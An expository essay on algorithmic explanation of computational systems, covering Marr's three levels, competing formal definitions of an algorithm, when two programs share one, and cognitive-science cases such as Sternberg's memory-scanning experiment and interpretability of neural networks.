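# Algorithmic explanation of computational systems and its limits

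## What it means to explain a system by its algorithm

An algorithmic explanation of a system describes the procedure it uses to turn inputs into outputs. For example, a schoolchild gets 431 from 274 plus 157 by adding the columns from right to left and carrying a one whenever a column comes to ten or more. This explanation doesn't mention her neurons or her pencil, and it would apply equally well to a machine that follows the same steps. It also lets us predict that she will write the units digit first, and that if she forgets one of the carries, her total will be off by ten or a hundred.

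Computer scientists routinely explain their own programs by describing the algorithms they run, but applying this method to systems that nobody programmed is more contentious. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), a driving idea of cognitive science over the past seventy years has been that the best explanations of thought often sit well above the level of neurons and describe computations over internal representations, which are states that stand for something. Cognitive scientists propose that the mind itself carries out an algorithm, which is a stronger claim than saying that a program can simulate it. A meteorologist's program can reproduce a storm without the storm following the program. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how artificial neural networks work inside, often make the same assumption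 about these networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes them as acquiring "neural algorithms" that turn an input into an output through a series of steps.

### Functions, algorithms, programs and machines

Two different algorithms can compute the same function. A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, whatever procedure produces it, and an algorithm is a finite procedure of steps over stated operations. For example, one rule for whole numbers doubles the number and then adds two, giving 2x + 2. Another adds one and then doubles, giving 2(x + 1). Starting from 3, the first rule goes through 6 and the second goes through 4, and both end at 8. Since 2(x + 1) = 2x + 2 for every whole number, the rules compute the same function, but they are different algorithms because they take different steps.

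*Lecture Notes on the Lambda Calculus* (Selinger, 2008) describes two ways mathematicians have thought about functions. The prevalent modern view treats a function as a set of input-output pairs, so two functions are equal if they give the same output for each input. On an older view, the usual one before the twentieth century, giving a function meant giving a rule for calculating it. Logicians call sameness of outputs extensional equality and sameness of rule intensional equality. Extensional equality is enough for most of mathematics, but not for programmers, because they also care how long a calculation takes and how much memory it uses, which depend on the rule.

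A program is even more specific than an algorithm. It is a procedure written out in full for one kind of machine. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky (2010) imagines a professor who teaches a class one algorithm and asks the students to program it. If they don't copy each other, they will write many different programs for the same algorithm. It is hard to say exactly when two programs share an algorithm, and Yanofsky thinks the answer is partly subjective. Similarly, one function can usually be computed by several algorithms. For example, mergesort and quicksort both compute the sorting function. Mergesort splits a list in half, sorts the halves and merges them, while quicksort picks one item and separates the rest into smaller and larger items. The level below programs consists of physical systems, such as laptops and perhaps brains. A program or physical system implements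 an algorithm when it carries out that algorithm.

These distinctions matter because outputs alone can't reveal the algorithm. Suppose a sealed box returns 2x + 2 for every number x, so that 3 gives 8. It could double the input and then add 2, or add 1 and then double, and testing more inputs won't show which. Someone who can open the box can also intervene, which means setting part of the system to a chosen value and observing what follows. If they set the intermediate result to 10, whatever the input was, a double-first box will give 12 and an add-first box will give 20. This test requires knowing which part holds the intermediate result, which is easy to find in a box one has built and much harder to find in a brain.

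### Marr's three levels

The best-known scheme for sorting such explanations comes from the study of vision. Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels, which he introduced using the example of a supermarket cash register.

At the computational level, we explain what a device computes and why. The cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and buying nothing together with an item should cost the same as the item alone. The total shouldn't depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund should cost nothing overall. These constraints rule out multiplication, because multiplying any price by zero gives zero.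 Marr says they define addition, but they are a little too weak for that, since they also hold for addition on a clock face, where 9 and 5 make 2.

An explanation at the level of representation and algorithm describes how the device represents numbers and what steps it uses to combine them. A cash register might use decimal digits and add them from right to left, carrying where necessary. The choice of representation affects which steps are easy. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is tedious in Roman numerals.

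The implementation level concerns the physical medium. A child adding with a pencil may use the same algorithm as a cash register adding with transistors. Marr also describes a tic-tac-toe machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, using an algorithm that many people had already programmed on ordinary computers.

An algorithmic explanation belongs to the middle level of Marr's scheme. Despite its name, his computational level covers the function and its purpose but not the procedure. The double-first and add-first boxes are alike at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, since a wide choice remains at each level even though hardware makes some algorithms more practical than others. Explaining some phenomena requires only one or two levels. The afterimage from staring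 at a light bulb, for example, is mainly a matter of the physical machinery of the eye. But few people would accept an explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, if it described a network of neurons with two stable states but omitted that the drawing fits two different solid shapes.

Biologists and philosophers of science often have another kind of explanation in mind, one that cites a mechanism. A mechanism is a set of parts whose activities and organisation together produce a phenomenon. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives the example of protein synthesis. The parts include ribosomes and messenger RNA, and the activities include the binding of the RNA to the ribosome at the start and the release of the finished protein at the end. The carrying rule for addition names no parts, and philosophers disagree about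 whether it can explain anything until someone has matched its steps to parts of the machine.

### Neural networks and what one may want explained

Artificial neural networks have made this disagreement matter in practice. A network is a large calculation arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from units in the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight (a number belonging to that connection), adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. One common function, called ReLU, changes negative sums to zero and leaves other sums unchanged. An input, such as the brightness values of an image, enters at the first layer, and the activations of the last layer are the output. A training program sets the weights, so nobody chooses them by hand. The program repeatedly runs the network on many examples, measures the errors and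 adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them.

A programmer who writes a sorting program can usually say which algorithm it uses. Nobody writes down the procedure that a trained neural network will follow. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes neural networks as grown rather than built. Researchers therefore have to look for the algorithm after training, and the network may not follow any procedure that deserves to be called one.

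Researchers also have to decide what they want to explain. They may want to know why a network gave a particular output, why it does well at its task, or how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried. An explanation that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

Erasmus and colleagues discuss a medical system that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. It has eighteen layers and was trained on 41,479 images. In testing, it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time. One can explain why it put an image in a given category by listing the pixel values and all the weights and connections, then deriving the output from them. One can explain why its answers are usually accurate by citing the training procedure and the training images. Neither explanation can replace the other, because the weights don't show why the system usually agrees with radiologists,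 and the training history isn't enough to derive the category of a particular image.

A further difficulty is that a proposed algorithm can match a network on every input tried and still be wrong about others. Erasmus and colleagues mention a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, meaning the number without its minus sign. Two ReLU units are enough for this. One multiplies the input by 1, the other multiplies it by −1, and the output is the sum of their activations. For 3 the activations are 3 and 0, and for −3 they are 0 and 3, so the output is 3 both times. Suppose an observer who has tried only positive numbers proposes that the network returns its input unchanged. This is correct for every positive number but wrong for negative numbers such as −3.

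Geiger and colleagues think that researchers are nearly always in this observer's position. Researchers see a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know about the rest, including what the system will do after further training. The task may also have no precise boundary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi even consider generalisation, success on inputs absent from the training data, the main thing an explanation of a network should explain. An algorithm would be most useful for explaining generalisation. A network that adds by carrying should cope with sums that were not in its training data, whereas one that has stored a table of answers will fail on them, even if the two have performed identically so far.

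### The trace that proves everything and explains little

A network's output on any input can always be explained by listing, in order, every multiplication, addition and application of ReLU that produced it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record, the trace of the computation, the "straightforward explanation". If the network is f, the input x and the output y, the trace is a formal proof that f(x) = y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless judge that such explanations are typically not good, because they are neither concise nor illuminating.

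For the input 3, the absolute-value network's trace has three lines: 1 × 3 = 3, keep it; −1 × 3 = −3, replace it with 0; 3 + 0 = 3. Every line is true, but they don't show that the network discards the sign. A reader has to work that out by thinking about other inputs, which is easy enough with three lines. The mammogram classifier's trace would run to many millions of similar lines, and a radiologist who read every one would still not know what in the image mattered.

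More measurements of a system's internals wouldn't obviously help explain it. Geiger and colleagues ask readers to imagine neuroscientists who can record every detail of a brain's activity and intervene on it with unlimited precision. They note that many authors over several decades have argued that even these scientists would be far from a good explanation of human thought. Researchers already have that degree of access to artificial neural networks, limited only by the cost of computing. In Marr's terms, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them, researchers know essentially everything about a network's implementation level but lack an account at the two levels above it, the algorithmic and the computational.

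Erasmus and colleagues disagree that the trace is a poor explanation. They hold that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes, though complexity makes it harder to understand, and that understanding depends on the reader as well as on the explanation. On their view, neural networks are already explainable, and the remaining work is interpretation, by which they mean turning one explanation into another that people find easier to understand. This is partly a dispute about the word "explanation", since both sides accept that a reader of the full trace may understand very little. But even for a patient reader, the trace covers only a single input, and it gives the steps that made a difference no more prominence than the rest.

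*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) points out that one could already call a network's complete list of weight matrices an algorithm, so a useful algorithm has to be substantially smaller than the network it describes. But a short description may be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that only produces the same outputs as the network from one whose steps match what happens inside it. People call both kinds "faithful." A double-first description of an add-first box is faithful to its outputs for every number but wrong about how the box works.

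Two questions remain. The first is what makes an algorithmic explanation correct, if agreement on every output is not enough. The second is when such an explanation is unavailable, since a system might have no description much shorter than its own trace, or might have one that nobody can find.

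## What an algorithm is and when two programs share one

To check whether a system follows one algorithm rather than another, we need to know when two algorithms are different. This was easy for the double-first and add-first boxes. It is harder for most real procedures, including one of the oldest. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. Textbooks usually describe it in terms of remainders: divide the larger number by the smaller, keep the smaller number and the remainder, and repeat until the remainder is zero. For 1071 and 462 this takes three steps:

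1071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last number we divided by, 21, is the answer.

Someone who can't divide can find the greatest common divisor by subtracting. Subtracting 462 from 1071 leaves 609, and subtracting it again leaves 147. Now 147 is the smaller number, so we subtract it from 462 three times, getting 315, 168 and 21. Subtracting 21 from 147 seven times then leaves 0. This takes 12 subtractions, and the answer is again 21. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, point out that Euclid's text is closer to the subtraction version, but that most mathematicians would call either version the Euclidean algorithm.

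Whether these are one algorithm or two depends on what an algorithm is, and theorists have proposed several definitions.

### Algorithms as abstract machines

In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing made the idea of a computable function precise. The logician Gurevich, in *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms*, argues that this left the idea of an algorithm undefined. A Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape, can simulate any algorithm. But its head may have to creep back and forth along the tape for a long time to reproduce a single step. Gurevich wanted machines that could match an algorithm step for step, and began with three postulates about sequential algorithms, which do a limited amount of work in each step:

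- Sequential time: an algorithm has a set of states, some of which are initial states, and a rule that turns each state into the next.
- Abstract state: each state is a set of objects with named functions and relations on them. The names and the set of objects stay the same throughout a run, and replacing the objects with others that play the same roles makes no difference.
- Bounded exploration: there is a finite list of expressions such that, whenever two states give all of them the same values, the algorithm makes the same changes in both.

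In Gurevich's version of Euclid's algorithm, a state contains the natural numbers, the remainder operation and three values that can change, a, b and d. If b is 0, the machine sets d to a. If b is 1, it sets d to 1. Otherwise it simultaneously replaces a with b and b with the remainder of a divided by b. Starting from 1071 and 462, the pair (a, b) becomes (462, 147), then (147, 21), then (21, 0), after which d becomes 21. The values of a, b, d, 0, 1 and the remainder determine every change, so the algorithm satisfies the third postulate. A procedure that checks in one step whether a network contains an unconnected point would violate it, because the procedure has to inspect the whole network even though it changes only one value.

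Gurevich proved that every procedure satisfying the postulates has an equivalent abstract state machine, whose program consists of assignments, if-then-else choices and blocks of instructions that take effect together. According to *Exact Exploration* (2024), all models of effective sequential computation satisfy the postulates, and so do idealised procedures for real numbers and for compass-and-straightedge constructions.

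"Equivalent" here means having the same states, the same initial states and the same rule for moving between them. This definition is so strict that a procedure setting x to 1 and then y to 2 is not equivalent to one that sets y first. The two versions of Euclid's algorithm are also not equivalent, because one does in a single step what takes the other several. Gurevich accepts that a looser definition might suit other goals, but the strict one gives a stronger theorem.

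### Algorithms as systems of equations

Moschovakis (2000), in *What Is an Algorithm?*, objects that many algorithms are not machines of any kind. Mergesort is the main example. A list with at most one item is already sorted, and for longer lists

sort(list) = merge(sort(first half), sort(second half)).

A machine that runs mergesort must sort the first half first, the second half first, or both at once. The equation for mergesort doesn't specify which, and many different machines therefore qualify equally as mergesort. Calling these machines equivalent because they all implement mergesort would assume that we already know what mergesort is.

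Students also prove facts about mergesort without choosing a machine, such as that sorting eight items takes at most 24 comparisons. Each half has four items and needs at most 8 comparisons, and merging the halves needs at most 7 more, so the sort needs at most 23 in total. The proof holds whichever half is sorted first.

Moschovakis therefore identifies algorithms with recursors. A recursor is a system of equations that define several unknowns in terms of the input and one another, together with a rule for reading the output from the solution. If there are several solutions, the recursor uses the least one. To find it, we start with nothing defined and apply the equations repeatedly, adding only the values they determine. Roughly, a machine implements a recursor when the recursor's computations fit inside the machine's.

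Two recursors model the same algorithm if they differ only in the order of their equations and how they represent their values. Moschovakis admits that this is still very strict. One program might calculate (x + 1) × (x + 1) by working out x + 1 twice, while another works it out once and reuses the result. The two programs have different recursors, although many programmers would make that change without thinking they had switched algorithms.

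### Algorithms as graphs of operations

In *Mathematical Informatics*, Thomas Seiller complains that abstract state machines don't separate algorithms from programs and that recursors leave out how a machine represents its data. Seiller defines an algorithm as a finite graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The points are stages of the procedure, and each arrow is labelled with an operation, such as taking a remainder. The operations come from an abstract data structure, a set of values and the operations allowed on them. A program is also a graph, but its arrows stand for basic instructions of a particular kind of machine, such as moving a tape by one cell. To implement an algorithm, one replaces each arrow with a small program that performs the named operation and joins these programs at the stages, a process Seiller calls "glueing".

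The labels can be more or less specific. If "remainder" means the remainder of whole numbers, the same procedure for polynomials, such as x² − 1, is a different algorithm. If it means any operation that obeys certain axioms, one algorithm covers both. Seiller allows for the broader reading because people use Euclid's name that broadly. Euclid gave the method for numbers in Book VII of the *Elements* and for magnitudes, such as the lengths of lines, in Book X.

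Every program that implements the twelve-subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm also implements the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. Two subtractions take 1071 to 609 and then to 147, which the remainder version does in one step. But a program can implement the remainder version without implementing the subtraction version. For example, it might find the remainder by long division and never produce the number 609.

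This is a problem for anyone who defines an algorithm as an equivalence class of programs. Yanofsky takes that view, and Middelburg's *On the Formalization of the Notion of an Algorithm* (2024) pursues a similar idea. An equivalence relation puts each program in exactly one class, so two different classes have no programs in common. But the set of programs for one version of Euclid's algorithm lies inside the set for the other, so the two sets can't both be equivalence classes. Seiller instead gets an ordering of algorithms from general to specific, in which a program that implements a specific algorithm also implements all the more general ones above it.

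Small changes can affect an algorithm's place in this ordering. Blass and colleagues write the subtraction version so that it stops as soon as the two numbers are equal. Given 1071 and 462, it stops after eleven subtractions, when both numbers are 21. Because it never reaches the final remainder of 0, it isn't obviously a special case of the remainder version, though it is surely just as much a version of Euclid's algorithm.

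### The search for a single notion of sameness

The two simplest criteria for deciding whether programs share an algorithm fail. The first requires only that the programs give the same outputs, which *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) describes as the weakest form of equivalence. All correct sorting programs would then share one algorithm. The second requires the programs to have identical text, but then adding a comment would create a new algorithm, as Doubrovinski notes in *A metric on programs computing the same function* (2025).

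Blass and colleagues argue that no single, precise equivalence relation in between captures what people mean by "the same algorithm" either. They were responding to the logician Richard Shore, who had asked for such a relation but had called the problem "probably pie-in-the-sky".

Part of their case is that competent people disagree about when two algorithms are the same. Suppose we change Euclid's algorithm to use the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller one, instead of the remainder. For 1071 and 462, both versions produce the same numbers. For 8 and 5, the ordinary version produces 3, 2, 1 and 0, while the new one produces 2, 1 and 0. People call both versions Euclid's algorithm, but it isn't clear that they should count as the same algorithm.

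People may also disagree about whether two programs share an algorithm because their purposes differ. Suppose that program P takes the output of program Q as its input. We could run Q once and store all its output, or store nothing and run Q again whenever P needs another character. The first method is faster, but the second needs much less memory. Someone using a device with little memory would have good reason to treat them as different algorithms, while someone with time and memory to spare might see the difference as an implementation detail.

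Even one person with a fixed purpose may not treat "the same algorithm" as an equivalence relation, which requires that if A is equivalent to B, and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Andreas Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time into their proper places, and merging the stacks in pairs. If each stack has one paper, this is mergesort. If one stack has all the papers, it is insertion sort, which is far slower for long lists. Changing the stack size slightly hardly seems to change the algorithm, but enough slight changes turn mergesort into insertion sort.

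This last argument is a version of the old puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap, and it would count equally against heaps. A theorist could draw a line at some stack size, but that line would be a stipulation, and Shore wanted a definition that captured existing usage. The argument from purposes seems harder to answer, because neither the person with the tiny device nor the person with the large one is making a mistake.

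If sameness comes in degrees, perhaps we should measure it. Doubrovinski defines a distance between programs that compute the same function, using rewriting rules that never change what any program computes. Each rule has a complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that carries it out. We score each chain of rules leading from one program to the other by the complexity of its most complex rule, and the distance is the lowest score. Doubrovinski proved that for every function, these distances have no upper limit. For any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no program can estimate them even roughly.

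Another drawback for our purposes is that the measure places mergesort and insertion sort close together, although they are standard examples of different algorithms. Both can be written as short programs, and a rule that replaces one short program with another, and leaves all other programs alone, is itself short.

### Are algorithms mathematical objects?

The proposals so far assume that an algorithm is a mathematical object, whether a machine, a system of equations or a graph. Dean (2016), in *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science*, calls this assumption algorithmic realism and rejects it. Dean adapts a puzzle about numbers from the philosopher Paul Benacerraf. Set theorists can define the number 2 as a certain set with two members or as one with a single member. Arithmetic works either way, and nothing about the number 2 makes either definition the right one.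 Similarly, if Euclid's algorithm were a particular Turing machine, it would have a definite number of states and an exact running time, but computer scientists attribute those properties to implementations. When they discuss the running time of the algorithm itself, they usually mean how fast it grows as the inputs get larger.

Grouping machines into classes might avoid arbitrary choices. The computer scientist Robin Milner suggested that two programs realise the same algorithm if each can simulate the other, with their important steps corresponding. Dean doubts that anyone can say in general which steps are important. Two programs for the same graph problem might store the graph as a table or as a list, so that adding a connection takes them different numbers of steps. If every step has to correspond, these programs don't share an algorithm. If only groups of steps have to correspond, we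 must decide how to group them. If groups could be any size, the programs would only have to agree at the start and the end. We normally choose sensible groups by looking at the steps of the algorithm we already believe the programs share, which makes the definition circular.

Mergesort also shows the difficulty of matching programs step by step. A program that sorts the left half first and one that sorts the right half first perform the same merges in different orders, so no pairing of their steps matches both the data being merged and the order of the merges.

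Dean concludes that our judgements about whether two programs share an algorithm are at least partly conventional, and that mathematicians don't need to settle them. A mathematician who uses an algorithm wants to know that it gives correct answers and how long it takes, and can prove both by analysing any one faithful implementation.

### Which operations count as single steps

People who want to explain how a system works can't set the question aside so easily, because they explain it by saying which algorithm it runs. A program that subtracts 462 from 1071 twice is running both the subtraction version and the remainder version of Euclid's algorithm. On Seiller's definition, it even runs an algorithm with a single arrow labelled "find the greatest common divisor". At the other extreme, if we accept the machine's instructions as the operations, the whole program is an algorithm that the machine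 runs.

Blass and colleagues describe a case where two algorithms can result in the same program. Suppose a Turing machine writes numbers as rows of strokes, so that 5 is five strokes. The natural way to divide on this machine is by repeated subtraction. If one programmer writes the remainder version for it and another writes the subtraction version, they may well produce the same program. We can't usefully ask which of the two algorithms the machine runs until we have said whether taking a remainder counts as one step.

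A claim that a system runs algorithm A is therefore incomplete without a list of primitive operations, which A treats as single steps. Another example from Blass and colleagues shows how much work one step can contain. One program reaches its answer by asking six yes-or-no questions, with each reply determining the next question. Another collects the replies to all 63 questions that might come up and looks up the answer in an enormous table. The two programs have the same algorithm if everything from the first question to the answer counts as one step, but not if each question counts as a step.

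The same issue affects work on neural networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method for detecting whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what that interpretation is, and applies it to toy models and pre-trained language models. But two networks could both use the remainder version of Euclid's algorithm and find remainders in different ways, so whether they share an interpretation depends on how much detail the interpretation includes.

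Moschovakis sees no harm in this dependence. Every recursor is built from operations taken as given, which for mergesort include comparing two items and removing the first item of a list. Once we have fixed these operations, it is a matter of fact whether a machine carries out the algorithm. We can check, for example, whether the machine computes 609 on the way from 1071 to 147. Descriptions at different levels of detail can also be true of the same program, since a program that subtracts repeatedly fits both versions of Euclid's algorithm.

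Dean thinks the dependence has a serious drawback. If the given operations can be anything, a theorist can make an algorithm look fast by counting a slow operation as one step. Computer scientists care about running times because they indicate how long an algorithm would take on a realistic machine, and in Dean's view they no longer indicate this under the accounts of Gurevich and Moschovakis. The same freedom can make an explanation empty. Anyone can declare "find the greatest common divisor" a primitive operation and then say, truthfully, that every program for the task runs the same one-step algorithm. This names the function without explaining how any of the programs compute it.

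This dependence on primitives causes little trouble when they are known in advance, as they are for someone working in a particular programming language. For brains and trained networks, they aren't given in advance. Two researchers who choose different primitives may name different algorithms for the same brain and both be right, which is a problem if they hoped to discover the algorithm it runs. Seiller also requires a useful algorithm to be much smaller than its program, which excludes the program itself but not the empty one-step algorithm. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn looked for the primitives among the basic operations that the system's fixed architecture provides.

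## The view that an algorithm explains without its mechanism

Pylyshyn and some other philosophers and cognitive scientists held that psychologists can explain a mental ability by finding its algorithm, even if nobody knows how neurons carry it out. They accepted that minds depend on brains but thought that physical detail adds nothing to some explanations. If we know that a child got a sum wrong because she forgot to carry, learning how her neurons fire won't help us understand the mistake any better.

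### Explaining an ability by simpler abilities

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, distinguished two ways to explain what something can do. One is to bring the ability under a general law. For example, some objects rise when released under water because water pushes every submerged object upwards with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces, and these objects weigh less than that water.

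The other way is to break the ability down into simpler ones. An assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one task and they work in an organised way. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe, as long as each instruction only calls for something they can already do, such as stirring. Cummins describes the larger ability as a "programmed" exercise of the simpler ones, meaning that a program or flow chart could set out how they are organised. We can break down the simpler abilities in turn, until we reach some that physical laws explain directly. So physical detail matters to Cummins, but mostly at the lowest level of the analysis.

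Some analyses of this kind explain little. Cummins gives the example of the noise the circulatory system makes, which is the combined sound of its parts. This analysis is true, but it only breaks a noise down into more noises. An analysis explains more when the simpler abilities are much less sophisticated than the original one and different in kind, so that it takes a complex program to get from one to the other. This standard also counts against the empty one-step algorithm "find the greatest common divisor".

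The more the program explains, the less the physical parts matter. Cummins thinks a person and a machine might solve a problem in ways that have substantially the same explanation. This is much less plausible for a bell and a synthesizer that make similar sounds, because a bell has no complex organisation for the synthesizer to share.

In a later essay, *Analysis and Subsumption in the Behaviorism of Hull*, Cummins argued that psychologists mainly need to explain capacities, and that causal laws are unsuited to this. Serban (2014), in *Towards Explanatory Pluralism in Cognitive Science*, objects that this view has created an artificial divide between psychology and the natural sciences. Cummins's own examples partly support the objection, since biologists also explain what an organism can do by analysing it into circulatory, digestive and nervous systems.

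A bigger problem is that an analysis can meet Cummins's standard for a good explanation and still be false of the system. For example, it could describe a box as doubling before it adds when the box actually adds first.

### One algorithm in many materials

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a mental state such as pain can't be a particular kind of brain state. An octopus can presumably feel pain, although its brain is very different from ours. Putnam suggested that octopuses and people share a functional organisation, a pattern of relations among inputs, internal states and behaviour. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for cases where different physical states realise the same mental state.

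Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in 1974. Economists have laws about money, but people can pay with banknotes, strings of shell beads or a signature on a cheque. A physical description of every payment would be a list of unrelated cases that omits what makes them all payments. Similarly, if a child and a cash register both add by carrying, an account of the child's neurons and the register's transistors would miss the method they share.

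William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that these comparisons tend to describe minds in less detail than brains. If we described human and octopus pain in as much detail as human and octopus neurons, we might find that the pain differs too. This is a serious problem for claims about algorithms, because whether two programs share an algorithm also depends on how much detail we include. Even if many materials could run an algorithm, we would also need evidence that a particular brain runs it.

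### Pylyshyn's strong equivalence

Pylyshyn tried to say what such evidence would have to show. A computer model is weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It is strongly equivalent only if it also goes through the same steps, using the same primitive operations. These primitives belong to what Pylyshyn called the functional architecture, the fixed set of basic operations and resources that a mind has, much as a programming language has a fixed set of basic commands.

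The architecture affects which algorithms are possible and how long they take. A Turing machine looking up an entry in a table has to move along its tape, so a longer table takes more time. A computer that can go straight to any memory location can do the lookup in nearly the same time regardless of the table's length. How a person's response times vary with the input is therefore evidence about the steps the person takes.

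Pylyshyn argued that an operation isn't a primitive of the architecture if people's beliefs and goals can change it. He applied this test to experiments by Stephen Kosslyn, in which people memorised a map and then took longer to shift their attention between places that were farther apart on it. Kosslyn took this as evidence that mental images have something like spatial distances built in. Pylyshyn asked people to judge the direction from one place on the imagined map to another instead, and found that distance no longer affected their times. He concluded that people in the original experiments had been imitating what they knew about looking across a real map.

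Pylyshyn's test is better at ruling out proposed primitives than at identifying real ones, because an operation that no belief can alter might still consist of several smaller steps. But the freedom to choose primitives made algorithmic explanations look arbitrary, and the test removes some of that freedom without relying on facts about neurons.

### Explaining by the function computed

Several philosophers have defended related views more recently. Daniel Weiskopf argues that cognitive models, such as models of how people recognise objects, can explain an ability even if their components don't match separate parts of the brain. One component might be spread over many brain regions, and one region might contribute to several components. We can still use the model to work out what would happen if a component worked differently.

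Anna-Mari Rusanen and Otto Lappi argue that some computational explanations concern formal relations between inputs and outputs rather than causes. For example, a cash register's total doesn't depend on the order in which goods are entered because addition doesn't depend on order. Frances Egan defends function-theoretic explanation, which identifies the mathematical function a system computes and shows how computing it helps the organism in its normal surroundings. One of her examples is a circuit that helps hold the eyes still. It computes an integral, adding up eye velocity over time to get eye position.

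Rusanen, Lappi and Egan defend a different kind of explanation from the one Cummins and Pylyshyn defend. It belongs to Marr's computational level, so it doesn't include the procedure that computes the function.

Mazviita Chirimuuta's main example comes from the visual cortex. Some neurons there respond strongly to a bar at one orientation, say vertical. If an experimenter adds a horizontal bar on top of it, the neuron's response drops, even though the horizontal bar alone has little effect on it. In 1992 David Heeger proposed a formula that accounts for this:

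R = E / (σ² + ΣE)

Here E is the neuron's response before adjustment, R is its adjusted response, ΣE is the total of the unadjusted responses across the local population, and σ² is a constant that controls where the response levels off. Suppose that E is 10, σ² is 10 and the vertical bar alone gives a total of 10. Then R = 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. If the horizontal bar excites other neurons and raises the total to 30, E stays the same but R falls to 10/(10 + 30) = 0.25. Neuroscientists call this operation divisive normalisation.

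Heeger and Matteo Carandini later proposed a physical mechanism for the division, a form of inhibition between neurons. Under this proposal, a drug that blocks one type of inhibition should have abolished the effect, but it did not. Researchers also found that the same formula fitted neurons in the retina, the auditory cortex and the fruit fly olfactory system, apparently with different mechanisms. By 2012 Carandini and Heeger were describing normalisation as a "canonical neural computation", a standard operation that brains use for many purposes.

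Chirimuuta argues that such different circuits behave alike because they face similar problems in coding information, and that a more detailed account of any one mechanism wouldn't explain the similarity. Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to resemble one another, so neurons that each respond to their own small region will send much the same information. Simulations by Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli showed that normalisation makes the neurons' signals more independent. The coding explanation also lets us work out what would happen in other circumstances, since neurons with a different coding problem should respond differently. Many philosophers who favour mechanisms regard being able to answer such questions as a mark of a real explanation.

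This account seems right about why normalisation is so common, but it doesn't explain how a particular circuit divides. Chirimuuta never claimed that neuroscientists could study computations in complete isolation from mechanisms, and she has since become more wary of computational models. Figdor's *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?* reports that Chirimuuta's later book, *The Brain Abstracted*, warns against taking the results of simplification literally. Brun, Konsman and Polger (2024), in *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, compare several accounts of computational explanation, including Chirimuuta's, and conclude that many, but not all, can meet the same standards as causal explanation. Other papers, including *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation*, argue in reply that canonical computations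 give no reason to set mechanisms aside.

### Sternberg's memory-scanning experiment

Pylyshyn's kind of explanation, unlike Egan's, requires evidence about steps. *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966) is a famous attempt to get that evidence from behaviour alone. Eight students saw a list of one to six digits, one at a time. Two seconds after the last digit, they got a warning signal and then a test digit. They pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the list and another if it hadn't. They were wrong on only 1.3% of trials, so the interesting measurement was how long they took to respond.

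Each extra digit in the list added about 38 milliseconds to the average response time, and a straight line accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the averages. A second experiment, in which six students used the same list for many trials, gave almost exactly the same slope. Corbin and Marquer's *Effect of a simple experimental control* cites a later review in which Sternberg gave a range of 35 to 45 milliseconds.

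Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one after another, at a rate of 25 to 30 per second, about four times as fast as they can silently name digits. The line starts at roughly 400 milliseconds because people also need time to see the digit and pull the lever, however long the list is.

The slopes also suggested when the search ends. If people stopped at the first match in a list of s digits, they would make an average of (s + 1)/2 comparisons for "yes" answers and s for "no" answers. Going from one digit to six would then add 2.5 comparisons, or 95 milliseconds, to "yes" times and 5 comparisons, or 190 milliseconds, to "no" times. Instead, the two slopes were about equal. They differed in the first experiment, but mainly because "yes" answers were unusually fast for lists of one digit. Sternberg concluded that the search is exhaustive, meaning that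 people go through the whole list even after finding a match. This could be faster than stopping at a match if checking whether a match has occurred is slow compared with making another comparison.

This is the kind of explanation that Cummins and Pylyshyn wanted. It breaks down the ability to recognise a digit into simple comparisons, describes how they are organised, and predicts response times for lists of other lengths, all without making claims about neurons.

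### How parallel search can imitate serial search

Sternberg ruled out one version of the idea that people compare the test digit with all the remembered digits at once. In this version, each comparison takes a variable amount of time, unaffected by the others, and the person answers when the slowest one finishes. Longer lists would take longer, because one of the comparisons is more likely to be slow, but each extra digit would add less time than the one before. The times in the experiment rose too steeply with list length to fit this version.

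The argument depends on extra comparisons not slowing each other down. If they share a limited capacity, parallel search can produce the same straight line as serial search. Suppose one comparison takes 38 milliseconds at full speed. Four comparisons then take 4 × 38 = 152 milliseconds, whether they run one after another at full speed or all at once at a quarter of full speed.

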